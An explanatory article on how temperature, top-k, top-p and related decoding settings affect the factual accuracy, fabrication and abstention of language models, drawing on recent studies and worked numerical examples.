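# How sampling and decoding settings affect the factual accuracy of language models

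## How a model chooses its next word, and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a program that calculates which tokens (words or parts of words) are likely to follow a given text. At each step, the model processes the text so far and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. A separate and much simpler procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text to produce the next token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

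A few numbers, called sampling settings, control how a model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more predictable or more varied. The same model can name the right city under one setting and the wrong city under another, so the settings affect how often it states falsehoods. They are rarely the largest influence. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about supplied documents. Accuracy differed by more than 70 percentage points between the best and worst models, but rarely by more than 3 points between the best and worst temperatures for any one model. However, changing a setting only requires changing one number, without retraining the model.

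### From scores to probabilities

The final layer of the model gives each token a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. At $T = 1$, the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

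A language model supplies a probability for every possible next token, and choosing from that list is a separate decision. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) therefore objects to saying that the model predicts the best next word. A high probability also doesn't mean that a statement is true. Training adjusts the model to match a body of text, and no term in the training objective measures whether that text is accurate. A probability of 0.7 is an estimate that the token would come next in 70% of comparable passages, so if most of those passages repeat a mistake, the model gives the mistake a high probability.

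Suppose someone asks a model where a little-known painter was born, and the next token can be one of four cities: Lyon (probability 0.50), Geneva (0.30), Turin (0.15) or Marseille (0.05).

Dividing every logit by the temperature $T$ before the exponential has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 become about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2 the power is 1/2, and they become about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Low temperature widens the most likely candidate's lead and high temperature narrows it, but no temperature above 0 changes the order of the candidates or removes any of them.

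### Picking one token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, in this case Lyon. The softmax is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, but as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. Software therefore treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. In principle, the same question then always gets the same answer, though small differences in computation on a provider's servers can change it.

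At any temperature above zero, decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable. Thousands of these pieces are very short, but their combined length makes errors likely over a long text. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one ($1 - 0.97^{500} \approx 1$), and the model then has to continue from it. Two common settings exclude the least likely tokens before the draw.

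Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $k = 2$, Lyon rises to 0.625 and Geneva to 0.375. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018) and temperature to Ackley and colleagues (1985). Top-k's weakness is that $k$ stays fixed while the model's certainty varies. A $k$ of 40 admits 39 bad candidates after "The capital of France is" but may exclude hundreds of good ones after "The story begins with".

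*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The number of tokens in this set, called the nucleus, varies with their probabilities. With $p = 0.9$, Lyon and Geneva reach only 0.80, so the nucleus also includes Turin, which brings the total to 0.95. Marseille is excluded, and the remaining three probabilities are rescaled to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

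| Setting | Lyon | Geneva | Turin | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

The settings also interact. By convention, software applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. At a temperature of 0.5, Lyon and Geneva have a combined probability of 0.93, so a top-p of 0.9 removes Turin as well as Marseille. At a temperature of 2, the three leading cities have a combined probability of only 0.88, so all four remain. The same top-p can therefore leave two, three or four candidates depending on the temperature, which makes a reported top-p hard to interpret if the temperature isn't also given.

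All these methods choose each token without considering what could follow it. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one, and retains the most probable results. Suppose the answer continues for one more token, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.40 after Lyon but 0.90 after Geneva. The path through Lyon then has probability $0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.20$, and the path through Geneva has probability $0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$. Beam search finds the Geneva path, which greedy decoding misses because it picks Lyon first.

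Beam search works well for translation, where the source text largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to repeat itself. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search with GPT-2, a model from 2019, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Conversational systems no longer use beam search.

### When the likeliest answer is false

If the painter was born in Lyon, every reduction in temperature raises the chance of a correct answer, from 0.38 at a temperature of 2 to 0.50 at 1, 0.68 at 0.5, and 1 at 0.

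If the painter was in fact born in Geneva, the model is always wrong at a temperature of 0, because it answers "Lyon" every time. Raising the temperature makes Geneva more likely, but only up to a probability of about 0.30, because no temperature can make it more likely than Lyon. Above a temperature of roughly 1.2, Geneva's probability falls again as Turin and Marseille become more likely. If the true answer is Marseille, a top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 rules it out altogether.

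Low temperature favours the model's leading answer, whether or not it is true. Over a large set of questions with one-token answers, the accuracy of greedy decoding is the share of questions on which the leading answer is true. The accuracy of sampling at a temperature of 1 is, on average, the mean probability that the model assigns to the true answer. Greedy decoding is more accurate when the first figure is higher than the second.

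*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% correctly. A random pick from 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 was correct 13.3% of the time. Yet for 44.3% of the questions, more than twice the greedy score, at least one of the candidate answers was right. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, with 1,000 tries per question. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability as a whole, which is roughly what beam search aims to do, scored only 22.3%.

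One question from that experiment is a real example of the Geneva case, with more lopsided probabilities. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also a BMW engine, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Greedy decoding gets this wrong every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 rarely corrects the error, producing "Volvo" about once in 80 attempts.

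Current models can be much less sensitive to temperature than the painter example suggests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four recent open-weight models, holding everything else fixed. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is to be expected when the leading candidate already holds nearly all the probability. With a split of 0.99 to 0.01, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changes the outcome on one draw in a hundred. Aboulalaâ notes that the later stages of training, which use human feedback, concentrate probability in this way without making the model correspondingly more accurate. A flat average can also hide offsetting changes, with Lyon-type questions gained and Geneva-type questions lost.

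The example is also simplified because real answers usually run to several tokens. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, treat a factual error as a case where the right first token of the answer has a lower logit than some other token. In eight models, they took questions where this had happened and raised the model's internal support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. The right first token then appeared in 83% to 93% of these cases, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. A decoding rule that fixed every first token would therefore still leave most of these answers wrong.

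### Fabrication, factual error, grounding and abstention

People commonly call all false output from language models "hallucination". The word covers several different failures, and changing the temperature may reduce some while increasing others.

A factual error is any false statement about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, even though many sources record the correct answer.

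Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific answer that the model invents when the right response is "I don't know" or that no answer exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Fabrications are almost always factual errors too, except for the occasional lucky guess, but the remedy differs. Some decoding rule might bring out the right name in the telephone example, but no rule can produce a birthday that the model never learned, except by chance, so the only good output is "I don't know".

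Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On the painter question, a model that guesses "Lyon" scores half a point on average if its probabilities are accurate, while a model that abstains scores zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

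More abstention is not always better. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false questions that did have answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Changing the temperature made little difference, so the wording of the question mattered far more than the decoding in these tests.

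Grounding means answering a question correctly from the documents supplied with it. A model fails at grounding if a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary puts it in the mountains. Roig measured grounding and fabrication on separate sets of questions. Grounding questions had an answer in a single document. Fabrication questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, answered 90% of the grounding questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the fabrication questions, a contrast that a single accuracy figure would hide.

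The separation matters for decoding because the same change of setting can improve grounding and worsen fabrication. An abstention is also text, so whether the model produces one depends on its probability. Suppose that the documents don't include the painter's birthplace. "Lyon" still has a probability of 0.50, the opening words of "The documents do not say" have 0.30, and other cities share the rest. The model fabricates 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at 0, because it then always picks the most likely option. Suppose also that the documents do contain the answer to another question, and that the right answer is the most likely option, with a probability of 0.50. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 then raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%.

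If the abstention had been the most likely option, greedy decoding would have eliminated the fabrication instead. Which case is more common depends on the model, so it has to be measured. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, Roig found that a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, while a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53%. The second figure is too close to an even split to justify raising the temperature as a rule, but it weakens the common advice that 0 is the safe choice for avoiding invented answers.

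### Who can change the decoding

The provider, the company that runs a model and offers it to others, has the most control. It chooses the default settings and decides which ones customers can change, and several leading models now accept only the default values. This restriction already affects research. Ling and colleagues added a downloadable model to their temperature test because some of the others had no adjustable temperature.

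The serving software, the program that runs the model and draws each word, can change results even when the settings stay the same. In Roig's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time on one group of servers, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 alike. On another group, the rate rose with temperature from 6.35% to 8.43%. The two groups had different chips, but no other model showed such a gap. Roig suspects the serving program, vLLM, whose versions on the two groups were about two months apart. If that is right, the software version affected this model's fabrication rate more than temperature did across the range tested.

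Developers who build products on a provider's model can send decoding settings with each request, where the provider accepts them. OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the documentation of a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists the usual settings and some that give finer control. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. At 0.2, it would remove Marseille and keep Turin. Logit bias adds a number to the logit of a chosen token, and a value of −100 in effect bans that token. If a developer leaves out the temperature, OpenRouter sets it to 1.0. Developers who choose their own settings have little theory to guide them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the search for a good temperature as ad hoc experimentation, repeated for each application.

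Ordinary users of chat products have the least control over decoding settings. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings those products use. A user can still reword a question, state that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, or ask again. Asking again draws another sample, so if the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.50, two draws in a row will both be "Lyon" a quarter of the time, whether or not the painter was born there. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can control every setting and choose the serving software.

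## Temperature and questions answered from memory

When a model answers without documents or web search, which researchers call closed-book question answering, it relies entirely on what its parameters retain from training. Experiments give only limited support to the common advice in prompting guides to use a low temperature for factual questions so that randomness adds fewer mistakes. Larger models are about equally accurate at every temperature between 0 and 1. Small models lose accuracy as the temperature rises, and above 1 a model can start to produce nonsense. Theory also suggests that many false answers would remain at any setting, because they concern facts too rare in the training data for the model to learn.

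### From 0 to 1

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on multiple-choice questions from ten standard problem sets, in subjects ranging from medicine to logic. Each model attempted every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. All nine models took a 100-question exam, and GPT-3.5 also took one with 1,000 questions. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly with temperature. For GPT-3.5 on the longer exam, the p-value was 0.40, so differences at least this large would arise by chance in 40% of such experiments even if temperature had no effect.

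This is weak evidence about factual memory. A hundred questions are too few to detect a change of one or two percentage points, and many of them tested reasoning or reading rather than recall. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, so the model has little chance to invent a false one.

The results for individual questions help explain the flat average. Models usually answered a question correctly on nearly every attempt or almost none, so changing the temperature had little effect. GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures on two problem sets, law-school logic puzzles and SAT mathematics. At a temperature of 0, its ten attempts at a question tended to succeed or fail together, while higher temperatures produced more mixed results. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the averages stayed similar. Renze and Guven still recommend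 a temperature of 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

Later tests asked models to answer in their own words. *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The comparison of temperatures 0 and 1 described in the previous section counted complete answers, which give both versions. The rate of outright failures, in which the model gave neither version or asserted a wrong one, changed slightly more. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced it by 1.4 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-35B and 0.4 in Qwen3.5-35B, but raised it by 0.9 in Gemma 4 31B. The largest of these changes equals only 15 of the 1,094 questions.

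*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test that is closer to ordinary chatbot use. After each opening question, a second model asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge looked up each source and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For coding questions, the judge looked for invented packages and functions instead. The table gives hallucination rates without web search for the two models that ran at more than one temperature.

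| Model and temperature | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, 0 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GLM-4.7, 0.6 | 64.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7, 1 | 69.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 0 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 1 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 25.2% | 59.6% |

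The averages barely changed with temperature, and Claude did slightly worse at 0 than at 1. GLM-4.7's rate varied most in legal cases, but it followed no trend, since it was lowest at 0.6. Each figure outside coding is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. Models sometimes repeated a false reference later in the same conversation, so the claims are not independent and differences of a few points could be noise. Web search had a much larger effect, cutting Claude's average from 60.0% to 30.2%. The comparison left out OpenAI's models because they did not accept a custom temperature.

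Fan and colleagues also cite Omar and colleagues (2025), who studied language models in clinical decision support and found that a temperature of 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

### Why one study found a steep fall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three standard sets of factual questions. They asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on every question set. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

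Much of the conflict comes from the choice of questions. Fastowski and colleagues first ran each model at a temperature of 0 and kept 1,000 questions per set that the model answered correctly. This removed every question on which a higher temperature could have helped, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that every question in a test has four candidate answers with the same probabilities as the four cities in the painter example: 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose also that the most probable answer is correct for half of the questions and the second most probable is correct for the other half. Fastowski and colleagues' selection method would keep the first half and discard the second.

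| Temperature | Accuracy on kept questions | Accuracy on discarded questions | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

Between 0 and 1, accuracy falls by 50 points on the kept questions but by only 10 on the whole test.

The selection suits the study's purpose of measuring how firmly a model holds a fact it can already produce. It is misleading only if someone reads the curve as the model's accuracy on questions in general or, as the paper itself does, as evidence against Renze and Guven.

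However, selection does not explain the whole fall. Gekhman and colleagues did not restrict their test to questions that the models had already answered correctly, and greedy decoding still beat sampling at a temperature of 1 by about 8 percentage points. Their models were about the size of the larger Llama model. Small models therefore seem to lose accuracy as temperature rises from 0 to 1, though much less than the curves for selected questions suggest.

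The temperature range matters too. Fastowski and colleagues tested ten temperatures, half of them above 1, while most of the other experiments stop at 1. When Renze and Guven raised GPT-3.5's temperature past 1, its accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent.

A calculation shows why the decline is so abrupt. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 0.8, the right token's probability is 0.99. It drops to 0.57 at 1.2, 0.17 at 1.5 and 0.03 at 2. Each irrelevant token is still far less likely than the right one, but a high temperature raises the probability of all 10,000. A top-k of 20 would remove nearly all of them and keep the right token at 0.94 even at a temperature of 2. How much accuracy falls at temperatures above 1 therefore depends heavily on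 whether another setting removes the unlikely tokens.

High temperatures are more likely to cause errors in longer answers, because each extra token is another chance of an error. This may be why Fastowski and colleagues found that high temperatures harmed numerical answers, such as years, the least and people's names the most.

To compare models, they recorded each fact's breaking temperature $t_b$, the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten attempts were correct. They combined it with the entropy $H$ of the answer at a temperature of 0, which runs from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when it is evenly split among ten candidate tokens. In its simplest form, the score is

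$$\text{score} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}, \qquad f = (1-H)(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}$$

A fact that a model kept recalling correctly at temperatures up to 2.0 scored 1. The average score was 0.76 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.81 for the 8-billion one, 0.86 for the 3-billion Qwen model and 0.94 for the 14-billion one, and 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models generally scored higher, but the 3-billion Qwen model beat the 8-billion Llama model, so training matters as well.

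Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on other tasks. They tested 12 open-weight models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, asking each question three times. None of their six tasks measured recall of facts, but larger models were less sensitive to temperature. In counterfactual reasoning, the performance of the most sensitive model with 1 to 4 billion parameters varied by 146% in relative terms across the range. For the most sensitive models with 6 to 13 billion and 40 to 80 billion parameters, the figures were 49% and 19%.

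A developer running a small model therefore has a reason to keep the temperature low for factual questions. The reason is much weaker for a large model that already runs at a temperature of 1 or below.

### The limit set by rare facts

No decoding rule can supply a fact that a model never learned. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of language models in industry, does not treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination, though a lower temperature does make answers more repeatable.

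In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a minimum rate for errors that come from such gaps in a model's knowledge. Their result covers arbitrary facts that a model cannot work out from general rules, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the model is calibrated, which they define to mean that the pieces of information it produces with a probability of about $z$ make up, on average, a share $z$ of real text.

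Calibration leads to false statements because real text is full of details about obscure people and events. A model that reproduces the statistics of real text has to write such details about as often. Where it has no information, the details will almost always be wrong.

We can estimate how many facts the training data missed with a method Alan Turing devised for this kind of problem, which counts the observations that occur exactly once. Suppose a training set contains ten birthday statements, of which five are about one person, three are about another, and one each is about two more people. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so about 20% of further birthday statements should be about people who do not appear in the set.

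Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $M$ is the share of one-off facts, $F$ is the number of true facts, $W$ is the number of possible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training documents. When falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large, the last two terms are tiny, so a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least about $M$. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, so false statements in the data cannot be the cause of these hallucinations.

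Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know":

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this version, $s$ is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the miscalibration.

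Birthdays have 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the examples are one-offs and there are 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum error rate drops to 7.7%. The paper's simpler statement, that 20% one-offs imply at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to $s$. With 100 million examples, that rate is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound cannot be much higher than 18.0%.

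No such minimum applies to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of academic papers recur in reference lists, CVs and indexes, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

Fan and colleagues' results fit this distinction between common and rare information. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, 38.6% of its claims had a faulty reference, but 83.9% had content that the source did not support. The researchers suggest that titles circulate widely online, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. In a separate set of 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about fictitious artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Models may have seen enough about the real ones in training to attempt an answer, but too little to answer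 correctly.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* provides more direct evidence that repetition matters. It counted the documents in a large web collection that supported each version of a fact. When support for the more common version was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, the failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and well-documented facts may be easier for other reasons. Still, this difference is several times the largest change in failures the study found between temperatures of 0 and 1.

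### What a lower temperature does to calibration

The bound concerns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, sampled at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature makes the output more concentrated than the training text, so $\delta$ usually grows and the guaranteed minimum error rate shrinks. The actual error rate need not fall with that minimum, so the bound does not show that lowering the temperature reduces errors.

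Suppose a model correctly gives the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about. For the other 20%, it spreads its probability almost evenly over 365 dates. At a temperature of 1, the model is calibrated and gives a wrong date 19.9% of the time. At 0, it always picks the most probable date, even if that date is only slightly ahead of the others. For the 20%, it therefore gives full probability to dates that are right only once in 365 cases. This raises $\delta$ from about 0 to about 0.2, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. The model still gives a wrong date about 19.9% of the time, but it now gives the same wrong date each time it is asked about a particular person.

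A wrong answer looks more reliable when a model repeats it across samples. *HACK* (2025) measured how closely a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning, and classed wrong answers with high agreement as "certain" hallucinations. Mistral models produced more of these at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

A lower temperature can reduce wrong answers if the model gives some probability to "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday, and each possible answer is a single token. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and splits the rest equally among 365 dates, at about 0.0025 each. The model then gives a date 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 18% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it always answers "I don't know", because no single date is as likely.

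This works only because the wrong answers are spread over many dates. If one wrong date were more likely than abstention, the model would give that date every time at a temperature of 0, as in the earlier example of the missing birthplace.

Most people use models that have been trained further after the base stage, and these models no longer meet the calibration assumption. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, since later training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite a later empirical study of hallucination, one-off facts and calibration by Miao and Kearns (2025).

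Later training does not eliminate the guesses, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten prominent tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives partial credit.

They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

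$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of −1, so the model scores better on average by abstaining.

Temperature cannot enforce such a threshold, because it only rescales the probabilities that the model already gives to its possible answers.

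## Temperature and questions about supplied documents

Many companies give language models contracts, reports and other documents and ask questions about them. The limit set by rare facts matters less here, because the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. It can still misread a document or invent something that no document contains. In Roig's study, the main evidence on the subject, temperature had little effect on either kind of error for most models. It had a clearer effect on repetition, as some models were much more likely at a temperature of 0 to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit.

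### A test built from invented facts

Roig's study, published in March 2026, covered 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters. It processed 172 billion tokens in 4,264 runs. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The documents were about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long. The study tested all 35 models at the shortest length, but only 26 could handle the middle length and 11 the longest.

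The test method comes from an earlier paper by Roig (2026), *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. Roig's program, RIKER, fills a database with invented facts about landlords, tenants and employees, then inserts those facts into templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Most test designers instead start with real documents and pay people to find the answers in them. No model can have seen RIKER's documents in training. The same people recur across the documents, so some questions, such as how many leases a particular landlord has, require information from several documents. Every correct answer is known in advance, so the program scores replies against an answer key instead of using a second model to judge them.

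The fabrication questions test whether a model makes up answers about people or details missing from the documents. The missing people's names come from the same pool as the names in the documents, so they look just as plausible. A question about a missing detail might ask for the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct replies are "Unknown" and "N/A". The earlier paper ran every model at a temperature of 0.4 and left the effect of temperature for later work.

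Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. Signal65, an analyst firm, supplied six of the study's seven servers. Its report *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) describes an ongoing collaboration with Kamiwaza. Both companies benefit if businesses worry about fabrication and test for it, but neither has an obvious stake in which temperature does best. A more important limitation is that the study used only English documents made from templates and left out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that many businesses use.

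### Small differences in accuracy

A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of Roig's 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but the margins were small. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median accuracy gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70.

A few models were more sensitive to temperature. The gap was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, so a large model can still be sensitive. Temperature also mattered more for questions that combined several documents, where the gap reached 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32,000 tokens and 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at 128,000 tokens.

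Roig later describes the 2-point gap as the accuracy advantage of temperature 0, which overstates that advantage. The gap is between the best and worst of four settings, and in 40% of combinations the best setting was not 0. Some of the gap is also noise, since the highest and lowest of four noisy results would differ even if temperature had no effect. When seven models ran at temperature 0 on both Nvidia and AMD chips, their overall accuracy differed by an average of 0.58 points between the two.

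### Do higher temperatures reduce fabrication?

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The evidence is that some temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations, a narrow majority of 53%.

This comparison sets temperature 0 against the best of three other temperatures. If temperature had no effect and the four results differed only through independent noise, each setting would have a one in four chance of coming out best. Temperature 0 would then win about 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations, but it won 42.

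A developer has to choose a single temperature, so it would be more useful to know how often 0.7, for example, produced less fabrication than 0. Roig does not report this, but the published count limits how often it could have happened. Temperature 0 was not the best of the four temperatures in 48 of the 90 combinations, so 0.7 beat it in at most those 48, or 53%. The same limit applies to 0.4 and to 1. If each of the three beat 0 in two-thirds of those 48 cases, each would have beaten it in only 32 of the 90 combinations, or 36%.

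The count does not establish the opposite claim, that a temperature of 0 reduces fabrication, partly because the 90 combinations are not independent. They cover only 72 pairs of model and document length, and the other 18 combinations repeat one of those pairs on different hardware. Many of the models are also closely related, such as Qwen3 235B and a compressed copy of it. If all 90 results were independent, 42 wins would be almost five standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The same share of wins would be about three standard deviations above it with 35 independent results, one for each model, and just over one with seven, one for each model family, which could easily be luck.

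The 25% baseline is also uncertain, because it assumes that the four results vary independently. The results at 0.4, 0.7 and 1 may well be correlated, since each averages over random draws from the same underlying probabilities, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the extreme case, the three higher temperatures would always give the same fabrication rate, and temperature 0 would be either better or worse than all of them. Temperature 0 would then have the lowest rate about half the time, close to the observed 47%, without any general advantage.

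On overall accuracy, temperature 0 beat all three alternatives at once in 60% of combinations, so it beat each one in at least 60%.

The size of the effect matters more to a developer than the number of wins. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy, and its lowest rate at any temperature on any hardware. At 32,000 tokens, the two rates are identical for 14 of the 35 models and less than 1 percentage point apart for another 14. The median difference is 0.2 points, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B (53.0% against 49.5%). These differences do not include each model's worst temperature, so the full range is probably wider.

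Chance alone can produce differences of this size. Qwen3 235B ran at a temperature of 0 on two servers with the same type of chip and fabricated answers to 24.0% of the trap questions on one and 21.6% on the other. Only Llama 3.1 70B gained more than 2.4 percentage points from a change of setting.

Endless repetition may also distort the comparison. Roig defines the fabrication rate as the error rate on trap questions, so a reply that never reaches an answer seems to count as a fabrication even if it contains nothing false. This would make temperature 0 look worse with long documents, where repetition is most common.

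For some models, document length had a much larger effect than temperature. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures tested.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
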